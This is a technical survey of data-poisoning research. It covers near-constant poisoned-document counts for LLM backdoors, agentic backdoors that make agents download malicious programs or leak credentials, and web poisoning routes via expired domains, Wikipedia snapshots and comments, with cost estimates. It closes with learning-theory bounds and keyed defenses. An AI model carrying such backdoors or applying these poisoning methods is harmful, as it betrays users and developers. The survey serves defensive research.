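An attacker who chooses the labels can always choose correct ones, and is therefore at least as strong as a clean-label attacker. But an attacker who can only flip labels on existing files is not always stronger or weaker than one who can only submit new files for the victim to label. The distinction between controlling labels and controlling inputs mostly disappears when developers pretrain a language model, because the model learns to predict the next piece of text, so whoever writes a document supplies both the inputs and the labels.

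Developers pretrain a language model on web text, then fine-tune it on example conversations and often on preference data, which records which of two answers somebody judged better. Anyone can publish on the web, whereas an attacker may have to infiltrate a contractor to reach the fine-tuning data. But a backdoor from pretraining has to survive all the later training, so neither kind of access is stronger in every case. Similarly, an attacker who submits ten thousand files in one day is not always stronger or weaker than one who submits ten a week for a year and checks the detector's verdicts along the way.

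### The near-constant number

Researchers used to state poisoning budgets mostly as a fraction of the training data. For a large language model, even a small fraction is a lot of text. For example, 0.1 percent of a 260-billion-token dataset is 260 million tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). If attackers needed a fixed fraction, larger models would be harder to poison because they train on more data.

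*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (October 2025), by Souly, Rando and colleagues at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and elsewhere, tested this by training models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch on about 20 tokens per parameter. The researchers also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. For each of these eight configurations, they inserted 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions in the training data. They ran every combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

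The backdoor made a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The researchers measured this effect by comparing the perplexity of the model's output with and without the trigger. Perplexity is higher for less predictable text. They counted an increase of more than 50 as a successful attack. The increase exceeded 200 at every model size with 250 or 500 documents, but the attack failed with 100.

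A poisoned document had 1,680 tokens on average, so 250 of them contained 420,000. As a fraction of the training data, for the smallest and largest models, that is

$$\frac{420{,}000}{12\times10^{9}}=0.0035\%\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{420{,}000}{260\times10^{9}}=0.00016\%$$

The largest model therefore needed a fraction about 22 times smaller. This means that a defense guarantee stated as a percentage of the training data is much stronger for a larger dataset. Suppose a defense works whenever poison makes up at most 0.001 percent of the tokens. For the largest model, that covers about 1,500 such documents, so the attack with 250 fails. The same attack succeeds against the smallest model, where the defense covers only 71.

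The researchers also resumed training an existing 6.9-billion-parameter model and planted a backdoor that switches its output from English to German. They varied the poisoned share of the data from 0.1 to 5 percent, and success again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had trained on. Putting many poisoned examples in the same training step made each one less effective. They suspect that a model needs a certain number of successive updates that include poisoned examples, but they left this for later work.

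Fine-tuning gave similar results. When they planted the German backdoor in GPT-3.5 Turbo, success passed 80 percent with between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. They fitted the success rate $s$ with

$$s=\left(\frac{2}{n}\right)^{0.9^{m}}$$

where $n$ is the size of the dataset and $m$ the number of poisoned examples. In this formula, the $m$ needed for a given success rate grows like $\log\log n$. Going from 1,000 examples to 100,000 raises the requirement for 80 percent success by only about a sixth. The researchers warn that other formulas could fit the same data, but the weak dependence on $n$ is clear from the raw results too. The learning rate, which sets how much each example changes the model, mattered far more. Lowering it by a factor of 16 raised the requirement from 20 poisoned examples to 90.

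Anthropic's own summary limits the finding to "simple backdoors designed to trigger low-stakes behaviors". *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reasonably objects that producing gibberish is very different from stealing data, and that frontier models are much larger than 13 billion parameters. The main experiments also stopped at pretraining. When Souly and colleagues trained their German-switching models to answer German questions in English, the backdoor almost disappeared from the 6.9-billion-parameter model. In GPT-3.5 Turbo, 100 examples cut the backdoor's success rate to below 30 percent. But this training directly targeted the planted behavior, and a developer who doesn't know about a backdoor might not think to do that.

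### Does the number hold for other backdoors?

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test so far in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on poisoned web text, then trained them on clean data to work as agents that carry out requests by issuing computer commands. The backdoor makes an agent download and run a program of the attacker's choice. The table shows how often the backdoor worked after all the training when the trigger was a rare string of characters. An attack counts as successful if at least one of 32 attempts produces the malicious command.

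| Poisoned documents | 0.6 billion parameters | 1.7 billion | 4 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 0% | 0% | Not tested |
| 2,500 | 0.1% | Not tested | 1.4% |
| 50,000 | 0.6% | 20.8% | 0.8% |

With a different trigger, an ordinary-looking file path, 250 documents also gave 0 percent at all three sizes, so that number was not enough for this more complex behavior. The effect in the bottom row does not look constant, but each figure comes from a single run. In another experiment with the rare string, three runs with the same settings ranged from 3.8 to 20 percent, so chance may explain much of the difference.

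Hu and colleagues used much shorter documents than those used in 2025, which makes the comparison less direct. Their reported poisoning rates imply about 200 tokens per document, so their 250 documents contained about 50,000 tokens, an eighth of the 2025 amount. Their 2,500 documents, with about 500,000 tokens, are a fairer comparison, and they did little better than the 250.

The attack works when the attacker can poison much more data. When poison made up 0.1 percent of 100 billion tokens, or roughly half a million documents, the file-path trigger succeeded 92.7 percent of the time on the largest model, 51.9 percent on the middle one and 13.1 percent on the smallest. All three models trained on the same amounts of clean and poisoned text, so the larger models were more vulnerable here.

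For fine-tuning, the evidence supports the idea that a backdoor needs a minimum number of poisoned examples, but that number varies between settings. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) trained an agent to leak a user's credentials once the date reaches 2026. They varied the numbers of poisoned and clean examples separately across 161 training runs. The backdoor never worked reliably with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when almost half the data was poisoned, and usually needed about 1,000. Near the threshold, four runs that differed only in their random seed had success rates from 23 to 99.7 percent.

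The share of poisoned examples still affected how well a backdoor stayed hidden. When poisoned examples did not outnumber clean ones, 31 of 36 working backdoors activated on at most 2 percent of requests without the trigger. When they did outnumber them, only 7 of 27 activated that rarely. An attacker who wants a hidden backdoor therefore needs a minimum number of poisoned examples but must keep their share of the data below a maximum.

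Other setups have very different thresholds. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) found a detectable effect with 15 poisoned examples and nearly certain success with 50, in one configuration of a 1.5-billion-parameter model. Kaneko tested more complex triggers, which required up to ten particular strings to appear together in an input. With nine strings, some attacks failed even with 10,000 training examples, and with ten, most failed. It is reasonable to expect a roughly constant threshold for a given behavior, trigger and training method, but 250 is not a general safety limit.

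### When clean data helps the attacker

All these experiments treat clean data as harmless or helpful to the defender. In November 2026, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues showed in *Homeopathic Learning* that clean data can strengthen poison. They told a teacher model to answer in German and had it continue 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. A student trained on these lists never answered in German. After the researchers added 100,000 lists for other users, written by the same model without the German instruction, the student answered in German 72 percent of the time when a question mentioned Michael and never otherwise.

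Longer training doesn't explain this. Repeating the original lists for the same number of training steps had no effect, and using 20 times as many poisoned lists without clean ones produced German at most 4 percent of the time. With the total fixed at 30,000 lists, success peaked at 58.7 percent when 30 percent of the lists were poisoned and fell to zero when none or all of them were.

They propose that every poisoned example contains both the number task and the name Michael, so nothing in those examples indicates which one goes with the hidden trait. Training tends to attach the trait to the task, so the trait doesn't appear in ordinary conversation. The clean lists have the same task without the trait, which makes the name the better predictor.

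The effect also occurred without a teacher model. In one experiment, the poison consisted of outdated bird names, which can make a model talk as if it lived in the nineteenth century. With 600 poisoned examples and 20,000 clean ones, a small Gemma model talked this way in 77.3 percent of its answers to Michael. With 100 poisoned examples and the same total, the rate was only 7.7 percent, so the attacker still needs a minimum number of poisoned examples.

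Clarke and colleagues point out that auditing a dataset on its own can miss such poison. An attacker could submit the clean lists too, and a filter would find nothing wrong with them, so the budget should count everything the attacker submits, not only the examples that look like poison.

### Choosing the unit

Near-constant numbers apply to backdoors. For an attacker who wants to make a model worse in general, the fraction seems to be the better unit. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, trained language models with different fractions $\varepsilon$ of corrupted text and measured the relative increase in perplexity on clean text. The damage approximately followed

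$$\Delta(\varepsilon)\approx C\,\varepsilon^{a}$$

They prove that if the training objective varies smoothly with $\varepsilon$ around a well-defined optimum, the exponent $a$ should generally be 2. The exponents they measured were not whole numbers, so real training must violate one of these assumptions. They suggest that the cause is data in which rare, extreme examples carry a lot of information. In a simplified linear model of such data, the exponent is $q/(q+2)$ if the number of parameters grows in proportion to the data and $2-2/q$ if there is far more data than parameters. A smaller $q$ means more extreme examples. For $q=3$, diluting the poison a hundredfold cuts the damage by a factor of about 16 in the first case and 460 in the second, compared with 10,000 for an exponent of 2. More clean data helps in every case, but perhaps much less than the theory that assumes smoothness predicts.

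The attacker's budget can also include the strength of the trigger. *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (Seddik and Seddik, 2026) analyzes a simple classifier in which a fraction $\pi$ of one class carries a trigger of strength $\alpha$ and a false label. If the classifier's internal features stay fixed during training, the attacker needs $\alpha\propto\pi^{-1/2}$. If it learns features, as modern networks do, $\alpha\propto\pi^{-1/4}$ is enough. Reducing the poisoned fraction to a hundredth then requires a trigger 3.2 times stronger instead of 10 times. Seddik and Seddik present this as consistent with the 2025 result, but it only partly explains that result. For the 22-fold difference between the smallest and largest models, the theory requires a trigger about twice as strong, whereas the actual attack used the same trigger throughout.

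Finally, the size of an attacker's budget depends on where in the pipeline it is measured. *Rapid Poison* (2026) studies a system that learns to block attacks on language models by generating variations on reported examples. The system turns 300 reports of one kind of attack into 1,000 training examples, or about 3.3 per report, so an attacker needs only 18 reports to get 60 poisoned examples into a training set of 6,000. An attacker who poisons web pages has to poison more pages than will end up in the training data, because most web pages never get into it.

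### Measuring access to web data

Most papers assume a poisoning budget. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023), by Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, instead investigated what an outsider could change in practice. Many image datasets are lists of web addresses with captions, and each user downloads the images. The lists rarely change after publication, but some of the domains expire, and whoever buys one can replace the images that later users download from it. The buyer can't change the captions, but can choose domains whose captions suit the attack. The attacker therefore has full control over the input but only indirect control over the label, which neither "clean-label" nor "label flipping" describes well.

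According to the survey *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), an attacker could poison 0.01 percent of the LAION-400M dataset, or around 40,000 images, for about $60.

The second route is to edit Wikipedia articles just before they are copied. Wikipedia publishes snapshots of its articles, which are captured in a predictable order. An attacker who can predict when an article will be captured can edit it shortly before, and the snapshot keeps the edit even if volunteers soon undo it. Souly and colleagues cite the 2023 study's estimate that an attacker could alter up to 6.5 percent of Wikipedia's text this way, and put this at 0.27 percent of the pretraining dataset Dolma. In the newer Dolma 3, Wikipedia accounts for only 0.067 percent of documents, so the same attacker would reach roughly 0.004 percent. The two figures count different things, text and documents, but they show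 how quickly an estimate of control can become outdated.

The 2023 researchers notified the maintainers of the affected datasets and recommended fixes that take little effort. A list of images can include a cryptographic hash of each image, a short fingerprint that lets users reject a file that has changed. This also rejects images that owners changed for harmless reasons, such as resizing. Wikipedia can take snapshots in random order, or wait long enough for volunteers to undo bad edits.

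Neither fix stops someone from posting on a page before anyone has collected it. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often a public comment would end up in training data. They sampled 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and found comments on 3.4 percent. They then replaced comments in the saved copies with their own text and ran the pages through the software used to build Dolma 3. The inserted text survived text extraction 71.9 percent of the time, and 5.5 percent of the remaining pages passed the quality filters. Overall,

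$$0.034\times0.719\times0.055\approx0.0013$$

or 0.13 percent of pages. To get 250 poisoned pages into a dataset, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages, of which about 6,300 would accept a comment. Advertisements, by contrast, don't work as a route, because their text is missing from the page source that Common Crawl saves.

The comparison with 250 documents favors the attacker. The inserted comments averaged 37.5 words, or perhaps 50 tokens, while the documents in the 2025 study averaged 1,680 tokens. If the amount of poisoned text matters, the attacker would need over 30 times as many comments. Graf and colleagues add that websites may block automated comments in ways that saved pages don't show, and that other developers filter their data differently.

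They also found that poisoning 0.1 percent of tokens with such text raised a 1.3-billion-parameter model's preference for one brand over another from 52.5 to 71.5 percent. After clean fine-tuning, only 2.6 percentage points of this effect remained, compared with 7.4 points in the smallest model, which had 65 million parameters. Larger models lost more of the poison's effect, the reverse of what Hu and colleagues found for agents. The two experiments used different behaviors, model sizes and fine-tuning data, and nobody has yet established which of these explains the opposite results.

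Graf and colleagues suggest that developers remove comments or filter them separately, give less weight to pages where anyone can post without logging in, and compare copies of a page from different dates. Website owners could require logins and limit how fast people post. These steps would lower individual factors in the calculation above, so a developer could measure how much each one reduces the attacker's budget.

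### When the poison arrives

A limit on the number of poisoned examples means little if an attacker can add more with almost no effort. *Temporal Robustness against Data Poisoning* (2023), by Wang and Feizi, proposes measuring an attack by time instead. The attacker removes a set $D_{\text{remove}}$ from the clean data and inserts a set $D_{\text{insert}}$. The attack's *earliness* is how long before training it began, and its *duration* is how long it lasted. If a company retrains its malware detector at the end of December and an attacker submitted poison only during March, the earliness is ten months and the duration is one month.

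A learner $f$ withstands attacks with earliness up to $\tau$ on an input $x_0$ with correct prediction $y_0$ if

$$f\big((D_{\text{clean}}\setminus D_{\text{remove}})\cup D_{\text{insert}},\,x_0\big)=y_0$$

for every pair of sets whose earliness is at most $\tau$, however many examples they contain. The definition for duration is the same with duration in place of earliness. An attack that began less than a month before training also lasted less than a month, so a learner that withstands every attack of up to a month's duration also withstands every attack with up to a month's earliness. The reverse is false, because a short attack may have happened long ago.

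How early an attacker adds data and how much they add are different measures of effort. A limit on how early they can start allows a million files uploaded the day before training, but not a single file uploaded years ago. Against the intrusion detector of Barreno and colleagues, an attack spread over more retrainings needed fewer points, so a patient attacker may do well under a limit on the number of points and badly under a limit on time.

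The order of the training data can also matter. When Souly and colleagues put all the poison at the start of fine-tuning, the clean examples that followed mostly removed the backdoor. Poison at the end worked if there were at least 100 examples and the learning rate stayed constant, but failed if the learning rate fell toward zero. Many training programs shuffle their data, which prevents the attacker from controlling the order.

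A defense based on time also needs dates that the attacker can't forge. A threat-intelligence platform can record when it received each file. Web datasets are harder to date, as the expired domains show. An address may have been on a list for years even if its image changed yesterday, so the developer has to date the content rather than the address.

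## Seeing the clean data and the learner's random choices

Some attackers see the clean data before choosing what to change, and some also know which random choices the training program will make. If hiding this information protects a learner, a company could use it as its secret key. Learning theorists have worked out how much an attacker gains from having it, and the gain is often smaller than one would expect.

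### Malicious, nasty and oblivious attackers

In 1985, Leslie Valiant defined a kind of corruption that theorists now call malicious noise. As Kearns and Li describe it in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, each time the learner requests an example, there is a fixed probability $\eta$ that the attacker supplies it. The attacker has unlimited computing power and knows the correct labels, the data distribution and the learner's current internal state, but not the learner's future coin flips or the clean examples still to come.

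Under malicious noise, the attacker controls a random subset of the examples. *PAC Learning with Nasty Noise* (Bshouty, Eiron and Kushilevitz, 1999) removes this restriction by letting the attacker see the complete clean sample and then replace any examples it chooses, up to a share of about $\eta$.

An oblivious attacker knows the data distribution $D$ but must act before anyone draws the sample. It can replace $D$ with any distribution $D'$ that changes the probability of every set of examples by at most $\eta$. The learner then receives independent draws from $D'$.

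| Attacker | Which examples it corrupts | What it sees first |
|---|---|---|
| Oblivious | A share $\eta$ of the distribution | The distribution |
| Malicious | Each example with probability $\eta$ | Also earlier examples and the learner's current state |
| Nasty | Any share $\eta$ of the sample | The distribution and the whole sample |

The nasty attacker is the sample-aware version of the oblivious one, since both can change a share $\eta$ of the data arbitrarily. Theorists call sample-aware attackers "adaptive", but security researchers use that word for attacks designed against a particular defense.

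### A limit that secrecy does not lower

Kearns and Li showed that malicious noise at rate $\eta$ can force an error rate of at least $\eta/(1-\eta)$. Their argument compares two situations that the learner cannot tell apart.

Suppose two detectors agree on every file except one app, and one of the two is correct. Copies of the app make up a share $p$ of the clean data. Whenever the attacker gets to supply an example, it supplies the app with the wrong label. The app then appears in the training data with its correct label at rate $(1-\eta)p$ and with the wrong label at rate $\eta$. These rates are equal if

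$$(1-\eta)\,p=\eta,\qquad\text{that is,}\qquad p=\frac{\eta}{1-\eta}$$

In that case the training data looks the same whichever detector is correct. Collecting more data doesn't help, because the labels stay evenly split. Any verdict the learner chooses is wrong in one of the two situations, and the mistake affects a share $p$ of all files. This share is $0.01/0.99$, or about 1.01 percent, for $\eta=1\%$ and about 11.1 percent for $\eta=10\%$. *Noise-tolerant Learning Near the Information-theoretic Bound* shows equivalently that no learner can guarantee an error of $\varepsilon$ if $\eta\ge\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)$, however many examples it has.

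The attacker in this proof never looks at the sample, the learner's internal state or its random choices, so hiding them wouldn't change the limit. The proof doesn't cover clean-label poisoning, because the attacker has to write wrong labels.

A detector that chooses its verdicts at random does lower the limit. If it flips a coin each time it scans the app, it is wrong half the time in both situations, and its expected error is only $p/2$. *Robust Learning with Optimal Error* (Blanc, 2026) proves that learners can get arbitrarily close to this reduced limit with a reasonable number of examples. The result holds for any class of models with a finite VC dimension, which is the largest number of inputs that models in the class can label in every possible way. The best earlier method with a similar number of examples had reduced the error only to six-sevenths of the Kearns and Li limit.

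A nasty attacker can do more damage because it can relabel existing copies of the app. Each change replaces a correct label with a wrong one, so the attacker can split the app's labels evenly between correct and wrong when the app makes up $2\eta$ of the data. The table gives the lowest error that a learner can guarantee in each case.

| Attacker and learner | Limit | $\eta=1\%$ | $\eta=10\%$ |
|---|---|---|---|
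| Malicious, fixed verdicts | $\eta/(1-\eta)$ | 1.01% | 11.1% |
| Malicious, random verdicts | $\tfrac12\,\eta/(1-\eta)$ | 0.51% | 5.6% |
| Nasty, fixed verdicts | $2\eta$ | 2% | 20% |
| Nasty, random verdicts | $\tfrac32\,\eta$ | 1.5% | 15% |
| Nasty, random verdicts, learner knows how inputs are distributed | $\eta$ | 1% | 10% |

These are averages over all files, so they don't help the app's developer if the detector blocks the app in half of all scans. The limits for fixed verdicts also depend on some input recurring often in the data. Blanc shows that without such inputs, a learner with fixed verdicts can do about as well as one with random verdicts.

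### When seeing the sample helps

Some learners are much more vulnerable to an attacker who sees the sample. In *On the power of adaptivity in statistical adversaries*, Blanc, Lange and colleagues (2021) describe an algorithm that receives fair coin flips and accepts if the number of heads is divisible by 100. In a large sample this happens about 1 percent of the time, and an oblivious attacker who biases the coin can hardly change that rate. A sample-aware attacker can count the heads and make the algorithm accept by changing at most 50 flips.

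That algorithm is contrived, and a better-designed one might not have the weakness. Blanc, Lange and colleagues prove that seeing the sample gives an attacker almost no advantage against statistical-query algorithms, which use only estimates of averages over the data, such as the share of malicious files that have a certain feature. For other algorithms, they propose a simple remedy in which the learner collects more examples than it needs and trains on a random subsample. They prove that this works against attackers who only add examples. It would therefore also protect the feature-selection method used in the 2020 separation result, which showed that data-aware attackers are stronger.

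Blanc and Valiant (2024), in *Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent*, extended the proof to attackers who delete, relabel or replace examples. Let $A$ be a learner that uses $n$ examples. The modified learner $A'$ collects $m$ examples, which the attacker may corrupt, then draws $n$ of them at random and runs $A$ on those. For any winning condition $W$,

$$\Big|\max_{\text{oblivious}}\Pr[W(A)=1]-\max_{\text{sample-aware}}\Pr[W(A')=1]\Big|\le\varepsilon
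\quad\text{if}\quad m=O\!\left(\frac{n^4(\ln k)^2}{\varepsilon^4}\right)$$

Both attackers can corrupt the same share of the data. The number $k$ is how many options the attacker has for each example, including leaving it unchanged. It is 2 for an attacker who can only delete examples, or only flip labels between "malicious" and "benign", and it is the number of possible examples for an attacker who can replace examples freely. A random subsample of clean data is itself a clean sample, so $A$ and $A'$ have the same baseline in the poisoning game. The best attackers' advantages therefore also differ by at most $\varepsilon$.

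The proof covers attacks that no oblivious attacker could copy directly. Suppose the clean data are fair coin flips and the attacker may change half of them. A sample-aware attacker can change whichever result is rarer, producing all heads half the time and all tails otherwise. Independent flips of a single coin never produce this pattern, but an oblivious attacker could get the same effect by choosing at random between a coin that always lands heads and one that always lands tails. Blanc and Valiant show that, after subsampling, every sample-aware attack is close to a random mixture of oblivious attacks. At least one attack in the mixture does as well as the mixture's average, so an oblivious attacker can use that one.

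For $n=1{,}000$, $\varepsilon=0.1$ and an attacker who only flips labels, the formula gives a requirement of nearly five quadrillion examples, even if its unknown constant is 1. The true requirement may be much lower, but it can't always be small. Blanc and Valiant describe a task, estimating how many different values a uniform distribution can take, in which letting the attacker see the sample before deleting examples raises the number needed from about $n$ to about $n^2$, or from a thousand to roughly a million.

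The theorem also requires that the attacker not know which examples the learner will draw. Otherwise the attacker could concentrate the corruption on those $n$ examples. With subsampling, the learner therefore has to keep a random draw secret instead of a large dataset, and the draw is much easier to change.

Later work shows that how much an attacker gains from seeing the clean data depends on the task. Lechner, Bie and Kamath (2025), in *On the Learnability of Distribution Classes with Adaptive Adversaries*, construct a class of distributions that a learner can estimate when an oblivious attacker adds examples but not when a sample-aware attacker does, however much data the learner collects. This doesn't contradict the equivalence theorem, because their examples come from an infinite set, which makes $k$ infinite. They call the class somewhat contrived. By contrast, *On the Sample Complexity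 of Robust Binary Hypothesis Testing* (2026) shows that a learner that only has to decide which of two known distributions the data came from needs about the same number of examples against both kinds of attacker, after a slight adjustment to the corruption rate.

### Choosing which examples disappear

*Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (Blanc, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compares the two attackers when the learner must run in a reasonable time. If the learner must work for every data distribution, the attackers are nearly equivalent. A learner with error $\varepsilon$ under malicious noise can be converted into one with error about $\varepsilon(1-\eta)+\eta$ under nasty noise at the same noise rate $\eta$.

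For a single known distribution, the gap between malicious and nasty noise can be arbitrarily large, under the standard cryptographic assumption that some functions are easy to compute but hard to invert. An efficient learner can solve some problems despite malicious noise, while no efficient learner reaches even 51 percent accuracy on the same problems with 10 or even 1,000 times less nasty noise.

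Blanc and Valiant's results suggest that this gap comes from the nasty attacker's ability to choose which clean examples to remove, rather than from its view of the whole sample. They show that malicious noise is equivalent to oblivious noise that only adds examples, and that nasty noise is equivalent to oblivious noise that can also remove them. For a company, this is a reason to protect stored files from deletion even if everyone can read them.

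### Random choices under targeted poisoning

The results so far mostly concern a learner's overall performance, but an attacker who wants one app blocked knows in advance which prediction to attack. In *Learning and certification under instance-targeted poisoning*, Gao, Karbasi and Mahmoody (2021) distinguish attackers who know the learner's random choices from those who don't, and give a defense for each case.

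If the random choices are secret, the learner can train on a small random subsample. With $n$ examples, of which the attacker may replace $b$, Gao and colleagues use a subsample of size $\sqrt{n/b}$. The probability that it contains any poison is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac nb}\cdot\frac bn=\sqrt{\frac bn}$$

If an attacker replaces 100 of a million files and the learner trains on 100 files chosen at random, the learner avoids all the poison at least 99 percent of the time. But if the attacker finds out which files the learner will use, it can replace every one of them.

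The defense against attackers who know the random choices is to divide the data into separate groups, train a model on each, and take a majority vote. Suppose the company divides its million files into 1,000 groups. The attacker's 100 replacements can affect at most 100 models, so the verdict on an app stands if at least 601 models would have been right without the attack. This holds even if the attacker knows how the company divided the files. The drawback is that the company has to deploy 1,000 models instead of one.

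Both guarantees assume that the poisoned share shrinks toward zero as the dataset grows. Hanneke, Mahmoody and colleagues (2022), in *On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning*, consider an attacker with a constant share $\eta$. If some model in the class labels everything correctly, the lowest error that a learner can guarantee is

$$\Theta(d\,\eta)$$

where $d$ is the VC dimension and $\Theta$ means "up to a constant factor". The untargeted limits have no factor of $d$. It appears here because the attacker can spend the whole budget on the part of the data that decides one prediction. If $d$ unrelated kinds of file are equally common, an attacker with 0.1 percent of all the data can corrupt about $0.1d$ percent of the files of one kind.

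A deterministic learner can reach this error by voting. Hanneke and colleagues divide the data into about $7\eta n$ groups, so the attacker can corrupt at most about one group in seven. Even with secret randomness, no learner can do better by more than a constant factor, so keeping the seed secret helps little in this setting.

Random choices matter more when no model is perfect. Suppose half the files that look exactly like a certain app are malicious and half are benign. Without an attack, any verdict is wrong half the time. A learner without random choices must switch from "benign" to "malicious" at some point as the number of malicious labels rises. That number varies by chance by roughly $\sqrt n$, so an attacker who can change somewhat more labels than that can usually push it across the switching point. Since the attacker knows the correct verdict, it can make the learner wrong almost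 every time. Hanneke and colleagues prove more generally that an attacker can force any learner without random choices to have at least about twice the best model's error.

Learners that make random choices can avoid this doubling. *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning* (Chornomaz, Koren and colleagues, 2025) proves that the lowest achievable excess error, the error beyond that of the best model, is about $\sqrt{d\eta}$, ignoring logarithmic factors. However, the paper's explicit bounds are loose. For $d=10$ and $\eta=0.1\%$, the lower bound on worst-case excess error is 0.3 percent, while the upper bound exceeds 100 percent and so guarantees nothing.

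Chornomaz and colleagues prove that any learner that relies on secret random choices can be replaced by one that does at least as well even when the attacker sees its random choices. The new learner draws a single random number $r$ between 0 and 1. For each file, it computes the probability $q$ that the original learner would call the file malicious, and calls the file malicious if $r\le q$.

For example, suppose a benign app has $q=0.30$ after training on clean data, and the best possible poison raises $q$ to 0.35. The attack succeeds against the original learner 35 percent of the time. It succeeds against the new learner if $r$ is at most 0.35, which also happens 35 percent of the time. If $r$ is larger, an attacker who knows $r$ learns only that the attack will fail.

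This requires the target to be independent of $r$. An attacker who learns that $r=0.34$ before picking a target can look for an app whose $q$ the poison would move past 0.34. So a company may be able to publish its random number, but it shouldn't keep the same one while attackers search for a suitable app. Estimating $q$ could also take a lot of computation, since the company might have to train many models.

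### Defenses with an explicit key

The keyed hypothesis tests of Cheng and colleagues transform new data with a secret key before testing it for poison. In a simple version, the key is a list of random weights, one for each feature. The company computes the weighted sum of each file's features, then compares the sums for the new files with those for trusted ones. An attacker who doesn't know the weights might match the average of every feature and still fail the test, because the sum also depends on how the features occur together.

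A key can't make such a test sensitive to very small amounts of poison. Suppose the company uses the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to compare 10,000 new files with 10,000 trusted ones. For every possible value, the test compares the share of files below that value in each set, then takes the largest difference. At the usual 5 percent significance level, this difference must be at least about 1.9 percentage points to count as a mismatch. Replacing ten files changes any such share by at most 0.1 points, whatever the key. The test could help against an attacker who has to shift much of the data, but it is unlikely to detect a backdoor that needs only a few examples.

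Researchers have more often used secret keys to defend trained models against altered inputs. Taran, Rezaeifar and Voloshynovskiy (2018), in *Bridging machine learning and cryptography in defence against adversarial attacks*, cite Kerckhoffs and assume that the attacker knows the system's design and training data and can see its classifications. Their system uses a secret key to shuffle the pixels of every image, both in training and in use. An attacker without the key can't easily work out which small changes to an image would change its classification.

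The pixels of a 28 by 28 image can be shuffled in $784!$ ways, so the key has about 6,400 bits, but its length is a poor measure of how hard it is to recover. Taran and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who could see the shuffled images would find the key easily, so they assume that the system hides those images. They also recommend a separate key for every copy of the classifier.

In *Block-wise Image Transformation with Secret Key for Adversarially Robust Defense*, AprilPyone and Kiya (2020) scramble small blocks of each image, noting that shuffling the whole image greatly reduces accuracy on more complex pictures. The company can change the key by retraining the model. On CIFAR-10, their best version correctly classified 92.30 percent of ordinary images and 91.48 percent of attacked ones, compared with 95.45 percent of ordinary images for an unprotected model. However, they assume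 that the attacker cannot see the model's outputs under the correct key. An online classifier gives those outputs to anyone who submits an image, so the result doesn't show that the defense works there.

Secret scrambling would probably do little against a backdoor. The company scrambles the poisoned training images with the same key it uses for later inputs, so a trigger in a fixed position becomes the same scrambled pattern every time. The model can learn that pattern, and the attacker doesn't need to know what it looks like.

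### Which secrets could serve as a key

Kerckhoffs's principle suggests three tests for a possible key. The company should be able to replace it, the model's outputs shouldn't reveal it in time to help an attacker, and the system should stay secure when everything else is public.

| Possible key | Easy to replace? | Safe from leaks through outputs? | Enough by itself? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random seed | Yes | Yes, if the company uses it once | For small budgets, with a suitable learner |
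| Data split | Yes | Yes, if the company redraws it each time | Only if it keeps most poison out of training |
| Clean validation set | No, someone has to vet new files | Only partly | No |
| Features | No | Only partly | Not known |

The random seed makes the best secret. An attacker may be able to work out from a trained model which files it learned from, but by then it is too late to change that training run. The seed protects the company only if it is drawn after the company stops accepting files and replaced for the next run. Many developers instead fix the seed so that they can repeat an experiment exactly.

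Even then, the protection is much weaker than a cipher key's. With the secret subsample of 100 files, an attacker who keeps 100 poisoned files among the million has up to a 1 percent chance of getting poison into each training run. If the company retrains weekly with a fresh seed, the chance that poison gets in at least once in a year can reach $1-0.99^{52}$, or 41 percent.

A data split is easy to redraw because the seed determines it. The split must stay secret if the learner trains on one small subsample, but not if models trained on separate groups vote. A company might also hold out some of its files to check the model, which is risky when all the files come from the same poisoned collection. Blanc, Huang and colleagues point out that a nasty attacker can make the held-out examples and the trained models depend on each other, which undermines this check. For instance, if the training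 and held-out sets contain the same backdoor, a model that has learned it will score well on the held-out files.

A separately vetted validation set avoids that problem, but it makes a poor key. An attacker can learn something about its contents each time the company accepts or rejects a retrained detector. Keeping the set secret also doesn't stop an attack on an app outside it. The set is valuable mainly because its contents are trustworthy. In Blanc's results, a trusted sample of inputs, even without labels, lowers the achievable error under nasty noise from $1.5\eta$ to $\eta$. This holds against an attacker who already knows the distribution the sample comes from.

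Secret features greatly weakened the StingRay attack on a linear malware detector, but nobody has proved a general guarantee for them. They are also hard to replace, and the detector's verdicts can reveal them. An attacker can scan two versions of a file that differ in one property. If the verdict changes, the detector must use that property or something related to it.

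## Testing defenses against attackers who know them

A company should expect attackers to find out how its defense works, apart from whatever serves as its key. Some machine-learning researchers had long assumed that attackers know the learning algorithm, but many still tested new defenses only against attacks that predated them. In 2019 Carlini and colleagues published a guide to testing that applied Kerckhoffs's principle to the defense itself. Testers should assume that the attacker knows everything about how the defense works except a small, replaceable secret, even if the attacker cannot see inside the model.

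An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of a particular defense. Older attacks can fail against a new defense for accidental reasons. For example, many attacks search for a harmful input by following the model's gradients, which show how the loss changes with each small change to the input. A defense may scramble the gradients without removing the harmful inputs, and an attacker who knows this can search in another way. Surviving a non-adaptive attack is therefore weak evidence that a defense would survive a better-informed attacker. For this reason, Carlini and colleagues consider tests with non-adaptive attacks "of very limited utility" and see no justification for studying an attacker who is unaware of the defense. Carlini and Wagner had used such an attacker in 2017, but only to show that some defenses failed even then.

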